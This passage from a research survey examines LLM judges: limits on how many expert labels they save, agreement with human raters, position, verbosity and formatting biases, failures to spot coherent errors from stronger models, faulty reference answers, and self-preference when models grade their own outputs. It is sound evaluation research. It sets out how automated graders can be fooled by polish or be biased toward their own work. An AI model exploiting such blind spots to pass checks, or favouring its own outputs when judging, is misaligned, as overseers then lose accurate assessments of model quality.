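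A better judge raises the limit gradually. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model, a label can be worth up to four, and if it makes a fifth as many, up to ten.

### Savings on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues measured ρ on existing benchmarks to see how many labels a judge could save. On MMLU, they graded models' answers against the judge's own answers. Using a judge less than doubled the value of each label, and often raised it by much less, except when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama-2 7B, a far weaker model. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the value less than doubled even when the strongest model they tried judged the weakest.

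A judge that is weaker overall might still be stronger in some subjects, so the paper also looked at each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the value of a label stayed below two in every subject. It exceeded two in six subjects when Anthropic's Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama-3.1 405B did.

For MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers with the majority vote of experts, leaving out ties. The value of a label came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. The theorem explains less here than on MMLU, because b is now a win rate. A model with evenly matched rivals wins about half its comparisons however capable it is, while GPT-4 agrees with experts about 85% of the time. The theorem doesn't apply in that case, because agreement is higher than b. But a judge that is right 85% of the time on both wins and losses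 has a ρ of 0.7, so a label would still be worth 1.96.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Judges have become much more accurate since, but so have the models they score, and the limit depends on which of the two makes more mistakes.

### Where the limit doesn't apply

The theorem assumes that the judge does no better at judging than the model does at the task. A sudoku checker breaks this assumption because it is always right about grids that the solver often gets wrong. A reference answer or a tool, such as a program that runs the model's code, can also raise a weak judge's agreement above the model's score. The saving can then exceed one half, by an amount that depends on the correlation the judge achieves.

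The savings increase a little when the judge gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, using the probability that Llama-3.1 405B gave to each model's answer. When the judged model was stronger than the judge or only slightly weaker, each ground-truth label was still worth less than two labels used without a judge. For Llama-3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, each was worth slightly more than two. The proof for probability scores covers only prediction-powered inference, so another method might do better.

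The limit also assumes that experts label a random sample. Wu, Nair and Candès show in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) that choosing the questions carefully can save more. Their method uses earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative about a new model, and adjusts its choices as the answers come in. It matched the precision of random sampling with as few as a fifth of the questions, without a judge. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), a different way of choosing questions cut the average squared error by up to 28% with 70 labels.

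Even where the correction works well, it only corrects an average. It can show that a judge underrates model B by about ten points, but not which of B's answers the judge got wrong. That is enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but an agent choosing between two plans needs the right score for each plan, which the judge's average bias doesn't provide.

### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

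The theorem covers only unbiased estimates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a small bias to reduce random scatter. They jointly estimate how often a model fails, the share of failures that the judge catches, and the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. They choose the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most likely, while keeping the judge's two rates within set limits.

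If the experts knew both error rates exactly, the factor of two would no longer apply. Each label would be worth

1 + (N/n)ρ²

labels, which keeps growing as the judge scores more outputs. Take ρ² = 0.4 and ten unlabelled verdicts for every label. Prediction-powered inference makes a label worth 1.6, and known error rates make it worth 5. With a hundred verdicts per label, the figures are 1.7 and 41. Once the error rates are known, the share of outputs that the judge accepts translates directly into the model's accuracy, so every extra verdict helps.

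Assuming the wrong error rates for a judge biases the corrected estimate. Suppose we assume that a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, but it really rejects only 65%. A model that is right half the time will then appear to be right 62.5% of the time, and the correction will turn this into 54% instead of 50%. More verdicts make the estimate more precise but don't remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that a wrong assumption can still improve the estimate when there are few labels, because random error is then a larger problem than bias. With more data, the unbiased estimate eventually becomes more accurate. When failures are rare, the rate at which the judge rejects correct outputs matters most. At a 5% failure rate, a small error in that rate biases the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the share of failures caught.

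In practice, Shen and colleagues compute the limits from the same expert labels that the method already uses. If the labelled sample contains 20 failures and the judge catches 16 of them, the method restricts the catch rate to between about 67% and 87%, which should contain the true rate with 75% probability. These limits add no outside knowledge, but they keep the estimated error rates plausible when labels are scarce. The gains are correspondingly modest. Average squared error fell by up to about 9% on toxic comments and on unsafe replies, and by up to about 30% when the method also treated the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately. The judges in the main tests were roughly ten times the size of the models they scored, so these results don't show how well the method works with a weaker judge. The theory also covers only fixed error rates, not limits computed from the labels.

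Larger savings would require reliable limits from another source, such as the judge's record on an earlier model. Models A and B show the risk of reusing such a record. For A, the judge accepts 87.5% of correct answers and every incorrect one. Applying these rates to B's score of 80 gives B an accuracy of 160%, which is obviously impossible, but a smaller error could easily go unnoticed.

The sure way to check the limits is to label a fresh random sample of the new model's outputs. Measuring a true negative rate of about 70% to within five points requires about 320 incorrect outputs. If the model is right 90% of the time, experts have to label about 3,200 outputs to find that many. Those labels are enough to estimate the model's accuracy to within about one point without the judge.

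## Tests of judges against human raters and known answers

Using a judge that makes as many mistakes as the model it scores can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, so a judge's usefulness depends on how many mistakes it makes and on which outputs. Researchers measure these mistakes by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's or by testing it on questions with known answers.

### Agreement with people

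The best-known comparison with people is still the 2023 MT-Bench study, in which GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time, roughly as often as the experts agreed with one another. The result did much to make language model judges popular, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

Norman and colleagues repeated the comparison in March and April 2026 with 21 judges from nine companies, and collected about 541,000 judgments. Besides MT-Bench, they used RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs of answers with the better one marked, and JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs labelled for correctness instead of preference.

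On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with the human votes ranged from 79% to 85%. Cohen's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower, probably in large part because of the missing ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap averaged about 10 points.

MT-Bench also hardly separates good judges from poor ones. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, agreed with the human votes 83.2% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, agreed 84.8% of the time. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the same two models scored 66.7% and 95.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

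A judge's rank depends heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. (The paper's summary gives the largest shift as 14 places, but Llama's is 15 in the full ranking.) Some of this movement is noise, because adjacent judges in the MT-Bench ranking differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average. But a judge can also be good at predicting which answer people will like and still be poor at noticing when that answer is wrong.

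Newer or larger judges aren't always better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested judges on four sets of human verdicts. One was LLMBar, where the worse answer in each pair has some superficial appeal. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, got 46% of these pairs right, which is worse than guessing. The 4-billion-parameter version got 62% and the 32-billion version 68%. But on PandaLM, a set of more ordinary comparisons, the smallest and largest versions scored 78% and 77%. Across four successive releases of MiniMax's model, accuracy never changed by more than about two points from one release to the next on any set, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A firm that switches to a newer release of its judge can't assume the new one is more accurate, or safely compare scores from before and after the switch.

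### Position, length and formatting

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and counted how often it chose the first answer. Since each answer in a pair came first once, an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of that rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.

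These last two judges were among the most biased in the study, but they were also the most consistent when they judged the same pair again in the same order. They scored about 0.99, where 1 means identical verdicts every time, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have picked them. All the tests ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word, so the high scores are partly due to that setting.

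Another measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. If one answer is correct and the judge picks a different one in each order, one of its two verdicts is wrong, so its error rate over both orders is at least half its flip rate.

| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Flip rate on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
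| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 67.6% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 36.7% |

Most judges had a higher flip rate on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, with the median rising from 9% to 17%, but the two best judges had a lower one. Position seems to matter most when a judge can't tell the answers apart by their content. The usual remedy is to keep only the verdicts that match in both orders, which leaves a judge like Qwen 3 8B without a verdict on more than a third of the pairs.

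Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reports that position bias is now negligible, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, even for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This result probably differs from that of Norman and colleagues because Soumik showed the judges two identical answers and let them declare a tie, which is easy when the texts match word for word. The pairs that Norman and colleagues used included close calls between different answers.

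The two studies also disagree about verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict, and it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik stretched answers to about 2.8 times their length in a way that should not have improved them, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the short version from the share for the long one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, so both clearly favoured the padded answers. GPT-4o was close to zero, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short version, at −0.12.

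The stretched answers are the better test because only the length is supposed to differ. In ordinary pairs, a longer answer may also be more complete, so a fair judge could favour it, and a judge biased against length could have a correlation near zero. When Soumik cut answers off so that the longer version was more complete, each of the five judges chose the longer version at least 88% of the time.

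The largest bias in Soumik's tests was for formatting. The judges compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale, four of the five judges favoured markdown by between 0.40 and 0.76, and the fifth, GPT-4o, by 0.10. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so two people compared 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges other than GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

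Asking a judge several times and taking a majority vote does little to correct such errors, because a judge that favours bullet points will do so in every vote. If five judges were each right 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 68% of the time. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of repeated votes were correlated, where 1 means that the votes are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for MiniMax judges. The majority of five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 48% of the time, compared with 46% for one vote. Mixing judges from different companies also improved accuracy less than it would have if their errors were independent.

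### When the raters can't tell

A judge's agreement with human raters shows that it is accurate only if the raters are accurate. Suppose raters choose the correct answer in 80% of pairs, and in the other 20% choose the wrong one because it sounds more confident. A judge that was always right would agree with them 80% of the time, while a judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the raters would agree every time and so score higher.

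Yang and colleagues compared their best judges with individual human raters. On PandaLM, the best judge had a kappa of 0.75 with the human labels, while the raters reached 0.92. On a set of answers to technical questions, the best judge reached 0.62 and the raters 0.56. Agreement figures can't show whether the judge was better than a typical rater there or was good at predicting what most raters would say.

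Long technical answers can make it hard to check a judge against human raters. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend wanted people to check a judge's choices between pairs of answers to hard questions. A small trial showed that this was too difficult, because the answers were so long that annotators lost track of details and the topics required expertise in too many fields.

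The hardest cases tend to drop out of the data even when people can check the answers. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had three analysts label each of 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. The analysts had a worked solution and could look things up, but for 13% of the answers they reached no consensus or agreed only that they weren't sure. The researchers reasonably removed these answers, because no label would have been trustworthy. Their results therefore describe judges only on cases that people could settle.

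### Does a judge have to be able to solve what it grades?

Tests with known answers avoid this problem because the correct verdict doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the output. Leading judges did poorly on one such test, JudgeBench, when it came out in 2024, but scores have risen quickly since. Norman and colleagues measured the scores in the table above with extended reasoning switched off or minimized wherever possible, so the scores may understate some judges' abilities. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) cites an accuracy of 78.6% for a version of Jev, one of the decision models that firms now sell for quick verdicts. That is about 12 points above GPT-4o's score.

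The best judges on JudgeBench can probably answer most of its questions themselves, so a high score doesn't show that a judge can grade work it couldn't do. To test whether judges can do this, Krumdick and colleagues recorded whether each judge could answer each question. Of their 200 questions, 40 were on mathematics and reasoning and came from MT-Bench. The rest were new questions on business and finance, with solutions by experts. Six models answered the questions, and five of them also acted as judges.

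When GPT-4o graded one answer at a time without a reference, its agreement with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on questions it had got wrong. The figures were 0.62 and 0.21 for Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.48 and 0.07 for Phi 4, a smaller model from Microsoft. Only Yi 1.5 34B did about equally badly on both kinds of question.

GPT-4o's kappa on all the questions together was 0.48, slightly higher than on either group alone. Kappa isn't an average, so the pooled figure can exceed both. Answers to easy questions are usually right and answers to hard ones usually wrong, and a judge that follows this pattern raises its pooled kappa even if it can't pick out the exceptions. The overall figure therefore hides that GPT-4o was close to useless as a judge on the questions it couldn't answer correctly itself.

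The low kappa on hard questions could have another cause. When the judge can't answer a question, the other models usually can't either, so the judge has mostly incorrect answers to grade. Judges tend to be too generous and do worse on incorrect answers in any case. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two effects by giving 11 judges answers from three weaker models on 21 tasks. The judges accepted too many of these answers. For example, the share that Mistral Large 2 accepted was 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

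They then calculated a partial correlation, which measures how strongly two things go together once a third has been taken into account. For each question, G records whether the judge can answer it, J whether its verdict is right, and A whether the answer it is grading is correct. If r stands for the ordinary correlation between two of these, then:

partial correlation of G and J = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

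Suppose the correlation is 0.45 between G and J, 0.5 between G and A, and 0.6 between J and A. The formula gives 0.15 / 0.69, or about 0.22, which is about half the original correlation between G and J. The paper reports 33 correlations adjusted this way, for 11 judges on three datasets. Of these, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that judging ability is largely independent of the ability to answer.

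That conclusion seems too strong, because two yes/no variables often can't have a correlation close to 1. If a judge could answer 70% of the questions and gave the right verdict on 90%, the ordinary correlation between G and J would be only about 0.51, even if the judge never misjudged an answer to a question it could solve. A partial correlation of 0.25 may therefore reflect a fairly strong dependence.

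The experiment by Krumdick and colleagues also included a more direct control. When GPT-4o received human-written solutions, its kappa on the questions it had got wrong rose from 0.21 to 0.67. The questions, the answers and the share of incorrect answers stayed the same, so the first figure was low because GPT-4o lacked the solutions.

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer ones. They took answers to hard questions, many of them about software or mathematics, and had a model plant one error in each. In one example, the model removed the condition from a command to delete inactive users from a database, so the command would have deleted every user. Qwen3-8B then revised each answer twice, once with feedback explaining the error and once without. The researchers kept the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the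 error, and asked Gemini 3 Flash which revision was better.

Gemini 3 Flash had tried to repair the same answers itself. It chose the right revision 87.7% of the time when it had repaired the answer without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback. This doesn't prove that being unable to fix an error made it a worse judge, since some errors may be harder for any model to notice. The labels came from another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose decisions about which errors had been fixed agreed well with a human check (kappa of 0.81).

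When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the original answers with the damaged versions, which differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It did much worse when comparing Gemini 3 Flash's revisions made with and without feedback. In the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, it chose that revision 54.6% of the time, and otherwise preferred the faulty one or declared a tie. Revisions made without feedback changed style more and content less, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge was favoring the more polished writing.

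### Mistakes that look like good work

How easily a judge spots an error also depends on which model made it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4o was the only commercial model. Each model then graded solutions from all 15, without reference answers. To compare error detection fairly, the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

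The judges accepted most correct solutions regardless of which model wrote them, but they rejected far fewer incorrect solutions when a stronger model wrote them. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Some of this drop might come from tendencies the two Qwen models share, but nearly all the judges showed the same trend.

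Weaker models often contradict themselves or make calculation errors, and a judge can notice these mistakes without understanding the problem well. A stronger model might overlook one case at the beginning and then reason correctly from there, so the solution is coherent but wrong. Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface errors in the solutions, and it found fewer in solutions by more capable models.

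Such a judge is of little use as a filter. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems, and a judge accepts 95% of its correct solutions. If the judge also rejects 68% of the incorrect ones, then 87% of the solutions it accepts are correct. If it rejects only 17% of them, the figure is 73%, compared with 70% without a judge. In the study, using GPT-4o as a judge on fairly easy mathematics problems narrowed the gap between two of Google's Gemma 2 models from 10.3 points to 2.5, because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to filter out. For the strongest models, GPT-4o helped little more than a judge with 7 billion parameters.

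Harder problems mainly increased the share of correct solutions that judges rejected. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so if their own solution was wrong, they rejected the right one. The judge's written reasoning showed this mistake in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

Unlike a sudoku checker, a judge that checks a solution by working out its own has to be about as capable as the solver, so checking loses much of its supposed advantage over producing. On problems of medium difficulty, the judges' accuracy was strongly correlated (above 0.9) with their ability to solve such problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65% (guessing would give 50%) as judges became more capable. Those judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the level may be higher now. Zhou and colleagues also tested models that reason at length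 before answering, and still found that stronger models' errors were harder to detect.

### Reference answers and how they fail

If judges fail because they can't solve the problem, a reference answer should help, and it does. Krumdick and colleagues gave their judges solutions written by people, solutions that each judge had written itself, or none. These are GPT-4o's kappas with the analysts when it graded single answers:

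| | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Questions it had answered incorrectly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Giving GPT-4o its own solution as a reference made almost no difference on questions it had got wrong, since the solution was wrong too. Its kappa did fall from 0.28 to 0.14 when it chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to such a question, but the sample was small enough for that drop to be chance. On questions it had answered correctly, its own solution raised its kappa from 0.51 to 0.78. Lin and colleagues also found that on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, judges did better with their own answers as references only once they could answer more than half the questions.

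A good reference can make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached a kappa of 0.63 on single answers when given human solutions, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own. On pairs, however, GPT-4o with its own solutions was ahead, 0.64 to 0.56. The analysts who provided the labels had worked from the human solutions, so a judge given the same solutions might agree with the analysts partly for that reason, even where the solutions were wrong.

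The judge's ability matters even when it has a reference answer, because comparing an answer with the reference takes more than matching words. Krumdick and colleagues tried choosing whichever of two answers was more similar to the human solution. The best similarity measure reached a kappa of 0.38, while language model judges given the same solution ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

The most important quality of a reference is correctness. In a test on questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges did almost as well with GPT-4o's solutions (a kappa of 0.61) as with human ones (0.69), after people had confirmed that GPT-4o's were right. The kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a solution to an unrelated question, but it fell to 0.21 with a subtly wrong solution. Confirming a solution is often quicker than writing one, so using GPT-4o's solutions could save some expert time.

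Wrong references also occur in real benchmarks. MT-Bench came with reference answers by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but a sign error in the reference leads to an area of 0 and the false conclusion that the three points lie on a line. A judge that relies on this reference will mark a correct answer as wrong.

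A judge can also ignore its reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told the judges to grade by the reference. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they changed the reference from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, so an answer naming Joyce John II counted as correct. Half the answers matched the reference and half didn't, so a judge that guessed would score 50%.

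GPT-4o's verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions, were 98.5% accurate with the original references and 49.8% accurate with randomly swapped ones. The most common failure was to reject an answer that matched the false reference, apparently because the reference contradicted the judge's own knowledge. The problem almost disappeared when the false reference matched the judge's own mistaken belief. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop in accuracy on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

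Models that reason at length before answering were consistently better at following the reference, but larger models were not. Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ, while the version that reasons first lost 13.8. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four question sets.

Whether a judge should overrule its reference depends on which of them is right. If the reference says that the triangle has no area, a good examiner would still mark 3 as correct, and Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges overrule wrong references in this way. Overruling is more dangerous when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. However, Lee and colleagues found that judges accepted swapped references more often on facts that change quickly than on settled ones.

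Their experiment doesn't show how often judges overrule a correct reference, because every swapped reference was false. Krumdick and colleagues provide better evidence, because they used human solutions as references. Even on questions GPT-4o had got wrong, where a correct reference contradicted its own answer, GPT-4o agreed with the analysts about as well as on questions it had got right.

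## Experiments in which a model scores its own answers and actions

GPT-4o was a poor judge of answers to questions it had got wrong, and its own answers to those questions could be even harder for it to grade. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It is easy to show that a model often prefers its own answers, but much harder to show that the preference is unwarranted.

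### One preference rate, three explanations

Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a rival's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers is correct each time. The judge prefers its own answer 60 times. Three very different judges (with invented counts) could produce this figure:

| | Judge with better answers | Judge that guesses | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where only its own answer is correct | 60 | 20 | 20 |
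| Times it prefers its own answer there | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Questions where only the rival's answer is correct | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Times it prefers its own answer there | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total preference for its own answer | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Times it prefers another model's wrong answer, put in place of its own | 0 of 40 | 40 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The judge with better answers is always right. The other two each prefer their own wrong answer on 40 of 80 questions, so even someone who knows the correct answers can't tell them apart by that count. The last row shows the difference between them. The guessing judge can't judge these questions, so it picks a wrong answer half the time, whoever wrote it. The biased judge goes wrong only when the wrong answer is its own.

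Early studies could not fill in most of this table. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, 2024) tested models on news summaries and found that models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. But a news article has no single correct summary, so a model that preferred its own might have written the better one.

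### Answers that can be checked

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from Llama-3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The tasks were mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and small programming tasks, where the correct answer is known. More accurate models preferred their own answers more often, and these preferences were mostly justified. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own.

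Yet when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the rival was right, it still preferred its own answer in 86% of cases. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong when its rival is right. Suppose a model is right in 95 of 100 comparisons and its rival is right in the other 5. If the model votes for its own answer in 90 of the 95 and 4 of the 5, then 90 of its 94 votes for itself, or 96%, are correct, but it has also preferred its own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

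Chen and colleagues use the term "harmful self-preference" for a model's vote for its own wrong answer. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the more accurate models tended to cast such votes more often. These votes are certainly harmful to anyone relying on the verdict, but the guessing judge in the table could cast them as well as the biased one.

### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

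Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the comparison in the table's last row. They took the questions on which the judge's answer was worse than the rival's and looked for other models whose answers were also worse than the rival's. Then they measured how likely the judge was to vote for those answers against the same rival:

excess = probability of voting for its own worse answer − probability of voting for another model's worse answer

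On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B had a 54% probability of voting for its own wrong answers and about 34% for other models' wrong answers, an excess of 20 points. Llama-3.1 8B had an excess of −5 points, because it was more easily taken in by other models' mistakes than by its own. (The 54% is well below the 86% that Chen and colleagues reported for the same model, probably in part because they counted final verdicts and the rerun averaged the probabilities behind them.)

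Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments of four earlier studies and concluded that the judge's uncertainty explains 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. This figure is a plain average of the percentage reductions for 50 combinations of model and dataset, some of which exceed 100%, as for Llama-3.1 8B on mathematics. The result is easier to interpret in percentage points. Over the same combinations, the judges had on average about a 39% probability of voting for their own answer when it was the worse one, and uncertainty left about 5 points of this unexplained.

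Much of the 39% was bound to disappear because the original measure counted every vote for the judge's own worse answer as self-preference, and any fallible judge sometimes picks the worse answer by mistake. The 5 points are an average. About half the results lost statistical significance, but on MMLU, the large multiple-choice set, the excess was still 23 points for Llama-3.3 70B and 19 for Qwen2.5-72B. On the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, however, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 20 points more likely to vote for another model's worse summary than for a worse summary of their own.

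The control works only if the judge's wrong answer is about as easy to reject as its replacement. This may not be true for strong judges, because Zhou and colleagues found that strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot. The excess could then come from the judge's mistake being more convincing. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results. This weakens the objection, but one solution can still be much more polished than another that reaches the same wrong answer.

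### Rubrics

Scoring with a rubric might leave less room for self-preference, because the judge answers narrower questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a particular test. They took the criteria that an output had failed and counted how often a judge wrongly marked them as met:

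ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the instructions about text, the 12 judges' ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. On code, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3 235B, at 0.8, showed no clear preference.

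The ratio of 20 is so high partly because GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly and so rarely passed another model's failure. A judge that passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20. A much worse judge that passes 40% and 60% has a ratio of only 1.5, although its gap is 20 percentage points rather than 19.

The difficulty of spotting GPT-5's failures doesn't seem to explain its result. When the researchers grouped outputs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 among the hardest outputs, though it was zero among the easiest. The pattern differs from model to model. GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 1.1 among the hardest outputs and higher ratios among the easier ones.

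This grouping can't rule out a less suspicious explanation. A model that misreads a problem when it writes the code will probably misread it the same way when it checks the code, so it would pass its own failures without favouring its own text. The effect on the score is the same, but hiding the author's name or telling the model to be impartial wouldn't help.

Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. Many of these criteria are matters of judgement, so they used the majority verdict of five large judges as the reference. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its usual leniency would predict, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 more. The Llama judges showed no self-preference. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.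 Even GPT-5's smaller effect matters for a ranking, because a few points can decide the order of leading models.

### Medical answers ranked by their own authors

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different models judged the same answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. The paper measured self-preference as the average rank the other seven models gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it.

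All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. It gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7. The gap was smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the average gap was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

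Claude Opus 5's results show why it helps to keep the answer fixed when comparing judges. Opus preferred its own answer to a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked its answers about second, so that figure alone isn't enough to show extreme bias. Its self-preference was 0.97 places, meaning it ranked its own answers that much higher than the other judges did. This is close to the maximum possible for Opus because no answer can rank higher than first. The measure therefore can't show whether Opus would have favoured weaker answers of its own more strongly.

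The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the scores showed a different pattern from the rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower. Both can happen because a strict judge can give its own answer a low score and the other answers even lower ones. Compared with the other judges, Terra is therefore biased against its own answers when a developer uses scores to decide whether an answer is good enough, and towards them when the developer uses rankings to choose the best one.

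Telling the judges which model had written each answer made little difference, lowering self-preference by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria didn't reduce it. Ansari and colleagues suggest that the judges respond to a shared style or a preferred kind of evidence. A model that favors thorough medical answers will write them and also rank them highly. Its ranking might even be better than the other judges'. The study can't show whether it is, because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers.

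### Where the studies conflict

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that models differ in whether they favour their own answers. They tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead, and used only pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as practically equal. They counted a judge's choice only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three did neither.

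Results ranged from LongCat-Flash-Chat, which chose its own answer in both orders in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did so in 19% against a baseline of 42%. The baseline is how often the judge chooses a designated answer in both orders when other models wrote both answers. Either answer can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the rate at which the judge chooses the same answer in both orders. It corrects for judges that change their choice when the order changes, but not for a judge's tastes, so a judge that likes bullet points and writes in them will still seem to favour itself.

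The measure also depends on GPT-5 and Gemini correctly judging that the answers are equally good, and their scores correlated at only 0.66. If they overlook faults in Claude's answers that Claude notices, Claude will appear biased against itself. Three people who grouped answers by quality agreed with the automatic classification on 80% of pairs chosen to be difficult. That agreement is fairly high, but the classification could still contain errors that consistently affect one model.

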